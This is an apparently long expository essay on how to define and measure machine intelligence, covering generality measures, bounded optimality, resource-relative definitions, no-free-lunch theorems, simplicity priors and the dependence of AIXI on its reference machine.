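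Psychologists measure general intelligence differently, with the *g factor*. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on some mental tests usually do well on others, and g is a statistical factor that explains much of this pattern. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues point out that the strength of g describes a group, not how general any one member is. A group with a strong g could still include a few extreme specialists. Copies of a single program can also distort g, just as they distort extrinsic difficulty. Researchers can calculate capability and spread from one agent's results, provided that the difficulty of the tasks isn't derived from a group.

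The measures can in principle apply to learning too, which is what Hassabis cares about. The tasks would then have to test whether an agent can acquire a skill, and their difficulty would depend on how much teaching the agent gets and what it already knows. For example, an animal can't learn to find food unless it can recognise food. The 2021 paper tests only existing skills and leaves learning to future research.

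### Why a small budget favours easy tasks

Hernández-Orallo also argues that agents with limited resources have a reason to become general in this sense, because easy tasks require fewer resources. Suppose there are ten equally likely fields, each with one task at every level of difficulty. A task of difficulty h requires 2<sup>h</sup> units of resources, and the agent has 60 units to divide among its tasks.

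- *Breadth.* The agent solves the first two levels in all ten fields. This costs 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 = 60 units, and it solves 20 tasks.
- *Depth.* The agent solves the first four levels in two fields. This costs 2 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 60 units, and it solves 8 tasks.

The broad agent scores better on both new measures. If each level is one unit wide, it has a capability of 2 and a spread of 0. The deep agent solves a fifth of the tasks at each of four levels, so its capability is only 0.8, and its spread is 1.6. If the resources a task needs rise steeply with its difficulty, a system can solve more tasks by doing the easy ones in every field. This answers the argument by Goldfeder and colleagues that a system does better by concentrating its energy on fewer tasks, although it does do better at those tasks.

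The result depends on every success being worth the same. If the reward for solving a task of difficulty h is 3<sup>h</sup>, breadth yields 10 × 3 + 10 × 9 = 120, while depth yields 2 × (3 + 9 + 27 + 81) = 240. If the agent doesn't have to solve easy tasks before hard ones, it can earn even more by solving one task each at levels 5, 4, 3 and 2. This uses exactly 60 units and yields 243 + 81 + 27 + 9 = 360, but the agent solves only four tasks and none at the easiest level.

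When the reward for a task is 2<sup>h</sup>, it equals the resources the task requires, and both strategies earn 60. Easy tasks are the better use of resources when rewards grow more slowly than the resources required, and hard tasks are better when rewards grow faster. At low levels of difficulty, even modest extra weight on hard tasks can change which strategy earns more. With the C-test's exponent e set to 1, a task of difficulty h counts h points, so breadth earns 30 and depth earns 20. With e set to 2, it counts h² points, so depth earns 60 and breadth earns 50. At high enough levels, the required resources, 2<sup>h</sup>, outgrow any such power of h, so very hard tasks stop being worthwhile.

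The fields must also be about equally likely. If the agent's two chosen fields make up more than half of the tasks it will meet, the deep strategy solves more tasks than the broad one, because it covers twice as many levels in those fields.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues make their case under the same conditions in their 2021 paper. They say they prove that, with limited resources and equally likely problems, high capability and high generality both help an agent to do as well as possible. They also run simulations that vary the pressure on agents to perform well and to save resources. They apply the same reasoning to evolution. If three situations are equally common and equally rewarding, a species that can cope with the two less demanding ones should be more likely to thrive than one that can cope only with the most demanding.

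They also acknowledge that real-world tasks differ in how likely they are and how well they are rewarded, which creates pressure to specialise. So the argument shows that limited resources lead to generality when no field matters much more than the others and hard tasks aren't rewarded enough to justify the extra resources they need, but not in general. Whether these conditions hold in an animal's surroundings, or in the work that people want machines to do, is an empirical question. In medicine, both breadth and specialisation can be useful, as with a doctor who can treat only minor complaints and a surgeon who can do one very difficult operation.

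Hernández-Orallo's view of how to weight tasks has also shifted. In 2014, he criticised Legg and Hutter's weights partly because they made easy tasks count for more, whereas the 2021 paper recommends giving a higher probability to problems that need fewer resources to solve. The two positions aren't strictly inconsistent, since the earlier one concerned descriptions of tasks and the later one concerns solutions. But giving easier problems more weight favours breadth by design, so anyone who uses such weights to show that generality is advantageous needs an independent reason for choosing them.

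### What full generality would make possible

A fully general agent would be predictable. If it solves one task, it also solves every easier one, so a few tests near its limit would show what it can and can't do. An agent that solves half the tasks at every level of difficulty has the same capability as one that solves every task up to difficulty 5, but a task's difficulty doesn't help predict whether the first agent will solve it. An agent that solves only tasks above difficulty 5 is just as predictable as a fully general one to anyone who knows how its success varies with difficulty. It would mainly surprise people who assumed that an agent able to solve hard tasks could also solve easy ones.

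Fully general agents would also be easy to compare, because the more capable of two would solve every task the other solves, and more. Agents that aren't fully general can't always be ranked this way. One might reach difficulty 3 in mathematics and 7 in languages, and another the reverse. They would have the same capability and the same spread, but each would solve tasks that the other can't. Barack and Jaegle deny that different agents' intelligences have a common scale. Fully general agents would be an exception if tasks had a common scale of difficulty.

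Limiting an agent's capability need not make it less general. If its limit falls from 5 to 3 in every field, its spread remains 0. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues suggest that restricting the resources AI systems can use could help make them safer while keeping them general.

Whether this works depends on which resources are restricted. The scrambling rule from the first section has a much lower Kt than a coin-toss rule, but its program takes far more steps than looking up answers in a stored list. A cap on steps could remove the easier task and leave the harder one, which would make the agent less general. A cap on storage could remove the harder task and leave the easier one. A restriction keeps an agent general only if it removes the hardest tasks first, and a limit on time or memory alone may not do that.

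## The view that intelligence is the best use of a given budget

A person with ten seconds to choose a chess move can't consider every line of play, so she makes a mistake only if she could have used the ten seconds better. Some researchers therefore judge an agent by the best that its hardware makes possible. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call this standard *bounded optimality*. An agent meets it if no other program would do better, on average, on the same machine and in the same environment.

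### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian treat an agent as a machine M that runs a program l. The machine's speed and memory determine which programs it can run, and L<sub>M</sub> is the set of these programs. The designer supplies a utility function, which gives a number to whatever happens in an environment E. The value V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs l in E. If there are several possible environments, V is the average over them, with more weight for the likelier ones. A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest value:

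$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \underset{l \in L_M}{\arg\max}\; V(l, M, E)$$

One of their examples is a computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess against grandmasters. Eight megabytes is 2<sup>26</sup> bits, or about 67 million, so the memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs. Few of them play legal chess, and nobody knows which is best. But the number is finite, so at least one program scores as well as any other. Some program therefore always meets the standard of bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian contrast it with three other standards, which are either impossible to meet or of little use in practice:

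- *Perfect rationality.* The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. This ignores the time needed to work out which action that is, so in chess no program on a real machine can do it.
- *Calculative rationality.* The agent eventually works out which action would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end has this property, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and would lose on time.
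- *Metalevel rationality.* For each decision, the agent carries out whichever computations lead to the best result after allowing for the time they take. But choosing the computations also takes time, and it is often harder than the original decision.

Suppose an agent has two methods of analysing a position. Method A scores 1 on half of the positions and 0.6 on the rest, while method B does the reverse. A metalevel-rational agent would pick the better method every time and score 1. On the actual machine, a program that works out which method suits each position has less time left for the analysis and scores only 0.7. A program that always uses method A averages 0.8. If these are the only options, the program that always uses method A is bounded-optimal, even though it uses the worse method on half of the positions. Russell and Subramanian judge whole programs because designers can choose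 a program, but choosing each action or computation separately uses up time.

The economist Herbert Simon had already pointed out that real people and firms have limited time to think. He studied *satisficing*, which means searching only until an option is good enough. Russell and Subramanian think satisficing describes many real agents well but gives no general method for designing better ones. More recently, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals under bounded resources.

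A limit on resources can also change what the best behaviour is, as in the Prisoners' Dilemma. Each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two players with unlimited resources play a fixed number of rounds, the only stable outcome is betrayal in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is a stable outcome in which the players mostly cooperate. So a designer can't always find the best limited agent by starting with an unlimited one and making it a little worse.

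### A mail sorter with deadlines

Russell and Subramanian calculate exactly which program is best for a machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine jams if it has not sorted a letter before the next one arrives. Its program is a fixed sequence of rules, for example neural networks of different sizes. Each rule takes a known time to recommend a bin, and its quality is the expected reward for following that recommendation. When a signal announces the next letter, the machine follows the best recommendation it has so far.

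Their small example has three rules:

| Rule | Quality | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| B | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| C | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

If the next letter always arrives after six seconds, the best program is rule B alone, because C doesn't finish in time. If there is no deadline but every second lowers the score by 0.05, the best program is rule C alone, which scores 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. Russell and Subramanian prove that one rule is always enough in both settings.

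A random deadline is different, because the machine may benefit from having a quick answer ready. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the program runs A and then B. The letter has a 50% chance of arriving between two and seven seconds, when only A has finished, and a 30% chance of arriving later, when B has finished too. The expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding C at the end doesn't change this, because C would finish after 14 seconds.

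Rule B alone also scores 0.25, since it finishes in time for half of the letters, so running A first has no advantage in this example. A quick rule is worth running first if it delays the better one only slightly. If A took one second instead of two, for instance, running A and then B would score 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter with 40 networks that take from 1 to 40 seconds. A network's accuracy rises with its running time, from 59% at one second to 99% at five. The sorter worked best at about six letters per minute. At that rate, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

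Finding the best sequence takes computation too. At least one best sequence runs its rules in order of increasing quality, so 40 rules leave 2<sup>40</sup> candidates, or about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian's method builds a table of the best partial sequences, which takes on the order of 1.3 million steps for these networks. But the designer does this calculation in advance, so it doesn't count towards the machine's budget. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) defines bounded optimality relative to a given class of programs, and here that class contains only fixed sequences of rules. The best of all the programs the machine could run would be much harder to find.

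An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no designer to do this work. Russell and Subramanian partly solve this problem for sorters that learn their rules from examples. If each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01, the resulting program is very likely to be within 0.04 of the optimum. But the learning still happens outside the agent. They point out that an agent that does its own learning may never settle on one best program, because it may have to keep rewriting itself as its circumstances change.

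### Allowing for a faster machine

Under strict bounded optimality, a slightly faster chip may change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker version, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program has this property if, for some fixed number k, the program on a machine k times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. The definition can also use k times more memory instead of speed.

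The factor k can't grow with the size of the problem. Suppose the best program for sorting n items takes n log<sub>2</sub> n steps. A program that takes five times as many steps qualifies with k = 5. A program that takes n<sup>2</sup> steps doesn't qualify, because to match the best program it would need a machine about 50,000 times faster for a million items and about 33 million times faster for a billion.

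This version allows one program to handle every kind of deadline. The program runs the best method for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on. If another program takes t seconds to answer, the first deadline in this series that is at least t is less than 2t, and all the deadlines up to and including that one add up to less than 4t. On a machine four times faster, this program therefore has an answer at least as good by time t, without knowing the deadline in advance.

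With the three rules above, the universal program runs A, then A again, then C. On the faster machine, A first finishes after half a second and C after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline falls at a random moment within ten seconds, the expected quality is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of the gain comes from the hardware, since a program that ran only C on the faster machine would score about 0.58. The universal program scores slightly lower but works with any deadline. When there is no deadline and the score falls with every second used, the program also needs a quality threshold at which to stop.

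Ignoring constant factors makes the theory easier to apply but weakens its link with real budgets. Suppose a problem's best program is 100 bits long, and checking an answer takes no longer than finding one. Levin search then counts as asymptotically optimal with k around 2<sup>100</sup>, but no machine could run it in a reasonable time. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program unless k were enormous, but the definition sets no limit on k.

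### Insufficient resources

Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he explains that an intelligent system has to run on finite hardware and be open to new information, even when this conflicts with information it already has. It also can't control when a new goal will turn up or how quickly it must respond.

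*Insufficient* means more than *limited* here. Every computer has limited resources, but most work only on tasks they have enough resources to finish. If a disk is too full to save a file, the computer leaves the user to decide what to delete. An ordinary algorithm that takes three seconds gives no answer after two and no better answer after seven. Wang thinks such systems need only computation, not intelligence. He uses this to explain why people stop calling a problem an AI problem once a program can solve it.

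Legg and Hutter reply that adding resource limits to a definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if every real system has such limits anyway. It is wrong if someone could find a vastly more powerful kind of computer without those limits, since it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

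The rat is a problem for measures that divide performance by resources, but Wang doesn't propose one. He argues that systems with limited and unlimited resources differ fundamentally, and that adding resources to the first kind doesn't necessarily turn it into the second. The powerful computer is a harder case for him. Suppose a system has too little time to compute the shortest delivery route, so it finds a good one by adapting earlier routes. If a faster processor lets it compute the shortest route, it performs better, but by Wang's account the task no longer takes intelligence. He accepts this, though most people would probably find it strange.

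### Goal achievement divided by computation

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, does divide performance by resources. He starts from Legg and Hutter's measure but lets someone choose how much each environment and each goal counts. He then defines the *efficient pragmatic general intelligence* of an agent π:

$$\Pi_{\mathrm{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu, g, T, Q} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,\frac{\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

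- ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment.
- V is the agent's expected success at the goal over a period T.
- τ is 1 if the length of that period makes sense for the goal and 0 if it doesn't.
- η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources.

Q combines computing time, memory and energy into a single positive number. Goertzel does this for simplicity, but it requires deciding how much each resource counts relative to the others. Which agent scores higher may depend on whether a second of computing counts as much as a megabyte of memory or as much as a gigabyte.

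A bigger problem is that an agent can score high by doing almost nothing. Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". Parrot always says "yes", is right half the time and uses 1 unit of resources per question. Solver works out each answer, is right 95% of the time and uses 1,000 units per question.

| Agent | Success | Resources | Success ÷ resources |
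|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Solver | 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.00095 |

Parrot scores more than 500 times as high as Solver. Solver couldn't match Parrot's score even by answering every question correctly, because success can't exceed 1. No agent that uses more than two units per question can beat Parrot.

Counting only success above chance reduces Parrot's score to zero, but this doesn't solve the problem. An agent that used one unit to do 1 percentage point better than chance would score 0.01, while Solver, at 45 points above chance, would score 0.00045. Another option is to subtract a penalty for resources instead of dividing by them, as Russell and Subramanian do when every second carries a penalty. At 0.0001 per unit, Solver scores 0.85 and Parrot about 0.5. At 0.001 per unit, Parrot still scores about 0.5, but Solver's score is negative. The ranking then depends on the size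 of the penalty, which is reasonable when the task determines it, as with electricity or a customer's time, but less reasonable in a definition of intelligence, where someone has to make it up.

Goertzel also suggests that success, time, memory and energy could be treated as separate objectives, which avoids having to decide how much success is worth a given amount of resources, or how to weigh one resource against another. One agent then ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Neither Parrot nor Solver ranks above the other, because one uses fewer resources and the other is more accurate. He treats an agent's breadth as a separate quantity, so an agent can be very efficient and still narrow.

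### Learning with little information

François Chollet counts a different kind of resource. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its *priors* (what it knows from the start) and its *experience* (what it learns about the task in training). For each task, the score is roughly

$$\text{value of the skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

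and a system's intelligence is the average over the tasks. All three quantities in the fraction are based on Kolmogorov complexity, relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. If that program is 1,000 bits long and the system already contains 200 bits of it, its priors are 0.2. Experience counts only information that is both relevant and new to the system, so repeating an example adds nothing once the system has absorbed it. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the program that the system can't get from its priors or from the simplest solution that worked in training.

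Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.3. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so dividing the difficulty by their sum gives 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. The second has priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.3, which gives 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The first system counts as twice as intelligent on this task because it needed half as much information.

This prevents a developer from getting a high score through unlimited training data or built-in answers. But the formula doesn't include computing time. A system that takes a century to learn a skill from three examples scores the same as one that learns it from them in a minute. Exhaustive search could therefore score very well, since it needs only a short program and makes good use of a few examples. Chollet acknowledges that computation, time, energy and risk also matter, and suggests that others could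 add them. He left them out because he considered efficiency with information the most useful guide for AI research at the time.

Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence also measures how quickly a system learns, but does not specify how much computing power it may use. A measure of learning for agents with finite compute would need to report both learning speed and compute, because a system with less data can often make up for it with more computation, and vice versa.

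### Generality for a stated budget

In the preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget. The budget covers computation, memory, training samples, time and the use of outside tools. An agent must meet nine conditions, including learning new tasks, transferring what it learns and coping with small changes to a task. To meet the condition for breadth, it must perform well enough on a large enough share of the tasks, for example 95%.

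Some of Majumdar's claims follow from these definitions. An agent's average score depends on the distribution, which sets how much each task counts, so whether the agent passes a given threshold also depends on it. If any distribution is allowed, all the weight could be on the agent's worst task, so the agent can't guarantee an average above its score on that task. Majumdar concludes that AGI is undefined until someone states the distribution. That is true of definitions that include a distribution, but it doesn't refute definitions that don't, such as solving every task up to some level of difficulty.

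The other claims need more than the definitions, and the proofs don't always supply it:

- *Fragility.* Majumdar claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make an agent lose its generality. The proof works only if the change is larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the agent may fail on 5% of tasks and currently fails on 1%, someone has to move just over 4% of the weight to a task that it fails. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at the limit.
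- *Robustness.* The preprint has a proof that an agent breaks the robustness condition if a change to the tasks hurts its performance on any share of them, however small. This holds only when the definition tolerates no failures at all. An agent that may do worse on 5% of tasks still passes if it does worse on 1%.
- *Transfer.* Majumdar takes a theorem from learning theory to rule out unlimited transfer between sets of tasks. The theorem limits the gap between an agent's average score on the tasks it trained on and its average on new tasks from the same distribution. It doesn't cover tasks from a different distribution.
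- *Certification.* Majumdar argues that no program can determine in every case whether an agent has AGI, and that an agent therefore can't certify itself or its successors. The argument uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. But that theorem is about programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have budgets. No program can tell in general whether another will ever stop, but any computer can find out whether it stops within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. With a finite set of tasks, a tester could likewise run the agent on all of them.

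Majumdar points out in the preprint that an agent's average performance usually changes with its budget, often with diminishing returns and sometimes with sudden jumps. Calling an agent general without stating its budget is therefore incomplete in practice, because the same program may fail most tasks when given a second for each but solve most of them when given an hour for each.

### A thermostat can be optimal too

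A simple thermostat senses whether a room is too cold or too warm, and can turn the heating on or off. It could run only four programs: always on, always off, on when the room is cold, and on when the room is warm. If its task is to keep the room comfortable, the third is best. An ordinary thermostat runs that program, so it is bounded-optimal. A chess program on a supercomputer probably isn't, because some undiscovered program for the same machine would almost certainly play better. If bounded optimality measured the amount of intelligence, the thermostat would be more intelligent than the chess program.

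So bounded optimality can't measure how intelligent a system is. Russell and Subramanian propose it as a goal for designers, not as such a measure. They describe AI as the study of bounded optimality, particularly for complex environments and reasonably powerful computers, which excludes thermostats. Wang's definition also excludes them, because a thermostat has all the knowledge and resources its goal requires. Neither approach gives a way to rank the remaining agents by intelligence.

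One way to rank the agents is to compare them at equal budgets. If both programs run on the supercomputer and face the same mixture of tasks, the thermostat's program still only switches the heating and fails at everything else. This comparison measures how well each program does with the same resources, rather than how close it comes to the best on its own machine. It also avoids the problem with Parrot and Solver, because an agent gets no credit for leaving most of its budget unused.

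Comparing systems on equal budgets works well for programs, because people can move them from one machine to another. Nobody can run a rat's brain on a supercomputer, so comparisons with animals can equalise only some resources, such as time or energy. The size of the budget can also change which system wins. Parrot beats Solver with one unit per question, because Solver can't finish, but loses with 1,000 units.

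A fuller answer is to report performance as a function of the budget. Suppose that three programs run on the same computer, and that these are their average scores on a mixture of tasks:

| Time per task | Thermostat program | Quick program | Searching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10 seconds | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 100 seconds | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The thermostat program comes last at every budget, so we can rank it without choosing one. Russell and Subramanian prove a similar result for the mail sorter. If one program's answer is at least as good as another's at every moment, the first program is at least as good overall, whenever the deadlines fall.

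By contrast, whether the quick program or the searching program ranks higher depends on how many tasks are urgent. If half of the tasks allow one second and half allow 100, the quick program averages 0.63 and the searching program about 0.53. If only a quarter allow one second and the rest allow 100, the quick program averages about 0.65 and the searching program about 0.69. A single score for each program would hide this change in ranking, and whoever produced the score would have to decide how often time is short.

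## Which tasks count: all possible ones or those the world poses

Changing the share of urgent tasks reversed the ranking of the quick program and the searching one. The larger dispute about generality also depends on which tasks go into the average. LeCun counts every possible rule, and by that count all finite systems do about equally badly. Hassabis judges people by what they have achieved in the world they live in, from chess to the 747.

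LeCun also relies on the *no-free-lunch theorems*. David Wolpert published the best-known version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997. By the learning theorem, if every possible yes-or-no rule counts equally, every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on inputs it hasn't seen. The search theorem is similar. Suppose that each of eight closed boxes may hold a prize, and that every arrangement of prizes is equally likely. No order of opening the boxes finds prizes faster on average than any other, even if the searcher changes the order in response to what the first boxes contain.

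### A proof on three bits

With three input bits there are 8 inputs and 256 rules. Suppose a learner sees the correct answers for six inputs and has to guess the answers for the other two, 110 and 111. Whatever the six answers are, exactly four of the 256 rules agree with them, one for each way of filling in the missing answers. The table shows how many of the two missing answers each of two learners guesses correctly under each of these four rules.

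| Correct answers for 110 and 111 | Learner that guesses no, no | Learner that guesses yes, no |
|---|---|---|
| no, no | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| yes, yes | 0 | 1 |

Each learner gets four guesses right out of eight. Any other pair of guesses would do equally well, because for each of the two unknown inputs, two of the four rules give yes and two give no. The same reasoning applies to each of the 64 possible combinations of the six known answers, so any learner gets half its guesses right on average over all 256 rules.

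*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the general version, which uses the same key step. When every rule counts equally, the answers on seen inputs carry no information about the answers on unseen ones. The theorem applies only to performance on unseen inputs. If the score also includes the six known inputs, a learner that remembers their answers gets an average of seven out of eight right.

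The proof holds however the learner arrives at its guesses, so unlimited memory and computing time wouldn't help. This argument differs from the counting bound. An agent with eight bits of memory can store any of the 256 rules, so the counting bound excludes none of them, but six answers still leave four rules possible, and the agent can't tell which one it faces. An agent that receives the whole rule in advance has nothing to guess but needs enough memory to store it.

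Writers often treat the no free lunch theorem and the argument from finite resources as one argument. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject definitions of true generality, then restate it as their argument about finite energy. More energy would ease that limit but wouldn't improve guesses about unseen inputs. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepts no free lunch as a constraint on practical, finite systems, but the theorem applies equally to infinite ones.

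Under the theorem, even a specialist does no better than any other learner when every rule counts equally. It does better only if its tasks are of a particular kind and its assumptions suit them. So the theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions, but not that they have to be narrow.

In another version of the no free lunch theorem, which doesn't use an average, every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that this matters only if the learner meets such a task, since failure is unimportant on problems nobody wants to solve.

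### The case for favouring simple rules

Goldblum and colleagues give the example of a learner that has seen a million 1s in a row. If every rule has the same weight, so that all sequences count equally, the next symbol is as likely to be a 0 as a 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of equal weights absurd for any real situation.

This is because almost all sequences have no pattern. At most a fraction 2<sup>1−k</sup> of n-bit strings can be produced by a program at least k bits shorter than the string. The sorting agent's rules are strings of 1,024 answers, and fewer than one in 500,000 of them can be produced by a program of 1,004 bits or less. So if all rules count equally, almost all of those counted are coin-toss rules.

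Lattimore and Hutter instead weight rules by simplicity, much as universal intelligence weights environments. Suppose that all six known answers in the three-bit example are no, and that the rule "always no" counts eight times as much as each of the other three rules that fit them. Guessing no on both remaining inputs then gets 82% of the answers right on average, while guessing yes gets 18%.

They prove that under such weights some learner does better than chance when the number of inputs is large and only a few remain unseen. If all the known answers are yes, this learner guesses yes for the rest. The rule "always yes" keeps at least a fixed weight however many inputs there are. The description of a rule with an exception among the unseen inputs must also include the exception's location, which takes more bits as the number of inputs grows, so the rule's weight shrinks towards zero. Unequal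 weights alone aren't enough. If the first six answers are always no and coin tosses decide the other two, the weights are very unequal, but no learner can predict the last two answers better than chance.

Lattimore and Hutter call their own result extremely weak, because it guarantees only some advantage over chance. A second result is more useful. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with the known answers. With N inputs, a small share θ of them known, and a rule of complexity K, the share of errors on the rest is at most roughly

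$$\frac{2K}{\theta N}$$

plus a contribution from constants of perhaps a few hundred bits each. For a million inputs, 10% of them known, and a rule of 100 bits, this gives 0.2%, or around 1% with the constants. For a patternless rule, K is about a million and the formula gives 20, which guarantees nothing.

The known answers also have to be a good sample. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, the rule is "yes if the first bit is 1", and the learner sees only the answers for the eight strings that start with 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always no", which is wrong on the other eight. If coin tosses decide which answers the learner sees, the learner will very likely find the right rule.

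No program can carry out this method in full, because finding the simplest rule requires computing Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. So far, then, there is a free lunch only for an ideal learner. Whether real learners get one depends on whether real tasks are simple and whether real learners favour simple rules.

### Tests on real data and neural networks

Goldblum and colleagues compressed two large datasets with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, and counted the size of the decompression program in the totals. A set of Amazon product reviews compressed to 393.2 megabytes, compared with 836.7 megabytes after the data was shuffled. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes, compared with 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. The difference shows that much of the saving came from patterns in the data, not just from an inefficient file format. The chance that random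 text would compress as well as the reviews did is less than 1 in 10<sup>1,292,913,987</sup>.

They then looked at the rules that connect inputs to labels. A trained network can serve as a compressed list of labels, whose length is the number of bits needed to describe the network, its code and its mistakes. For most of the data tables they tried, and for two standard image sets, this length was well below that of a plain list. The paper also proves that this much compression is impossible for random labels. A network that takes a million bits to describe can shorten a list of 100 million random yes-or-no labels by only about 1%. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this result depends on the learner's size, so it connects no free lunch to the counting bound.

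Goldblum and colleagues next took networks built for vision, which assume that neighbouring pixels are related, and gave them tables on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on adverts, with each column as one pixel. The networks still predicted well, although the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. The trained networks could be compressed enough to explain most of their accuracy. The result shows that local wiring doesn't prevent learning from data without a spatial layout. It doesn't refute LeCun's prediction that the child with the scrambled optic nerve would see worse, because a table has no original layout to compare with.

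Language models also favour simple sequences. The team generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability that versions of GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula.

The evidence is weaker for untrained networks. The team generated 100,000 strings of 100 bits from each of several sources and measured the length of the shortest pattern that produces each string when repeated. The average length was 98.36 bits for random strings, 98.00 for an untrained GPT-2 and 60.81 for the same model after training. With so many strings, the 0.36-bit difference between the untrained model and random strings is certainly not due to chance, but it is small. An average may not show a strong preference for the few very simple strings. In a test on ten-bit strings, untrained models did produce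 such strings far more often than chance. Still, most of the preference for simplicity in the 100-bit test came from training on human-written text.

The last experiment combined two image classifiers. GoogLeNet is a small network that does well on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ViT-B/16 is a larger one that does better on ImageNet, a much bigger dataset. The combined model takes a weighted average of their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network.

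| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combined model nearly matches the better network on every dataset, though it scores about three points lower on CIFAR-100. Nobody has to choose a network by hand for each dataset, but the combined model has to run both.

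Goldblum and colleagues take this idea much further. They calculate that if someone tests 100 million models on the same 20,000 examples and picks the best, there is a more than 99% probability that its accuracy on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. That amount of data is manageable, but the computing time is an obstacle. If each model took an hour to train, one computer would need more than 11,000 years to train them all.

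These experiments are strong evidence that the no-free-lunch average is the wrong one for the datasets researchers use, but weaker evidence about the world as a whole. People rarely collect and label a dataset unless they expect they can predict something from it, so standard datasets are a sample of the patterns people already suspected. Goldblum and colleagues accept that their findings may not hold for every dataset, because nobody can prove mathematically what real data are like.

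### Simple on which machine?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, and so does the claim that the world favours simple rules. This dependence matters little for prediction. If a sequence takes 50 more bits to describe on one machine than on another, a predictor that favours simple sequences may make a few dozen extra mistakes before it gets the rest right.

The choice of reference machine can matter a great deal for agents that act. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad choice can make AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, perform very badly. Suppose AIXI has two buttons. The left one brings a total reward of 0.02, and the right one would bring 1, the maximum. A badly chosen machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left but gives no reward ever again once it presses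 right, an outcome Leike and Hutter call "hell".

In this construction, the hell environment starts with a weight of 1/2, and the normal environments share a total weight of ε/2. With ε = 0.01, AIXI assigns hell a probability of about 0.99. Pressing the right button gives no reward in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most about 0.0099. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from that. It never gets evidence that it is wrong, because hell looks the same as a normal environment until it presses right.

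The same method works for any computable policy. AIXI can therefore score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible universal intelligence if the measure uses an ordinary machine and AIXI uses a bad one. With a different choice of machine for the measure, "do nothing" scores close to the maximum. This undermines universal intelligence as an absolute scale, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory.

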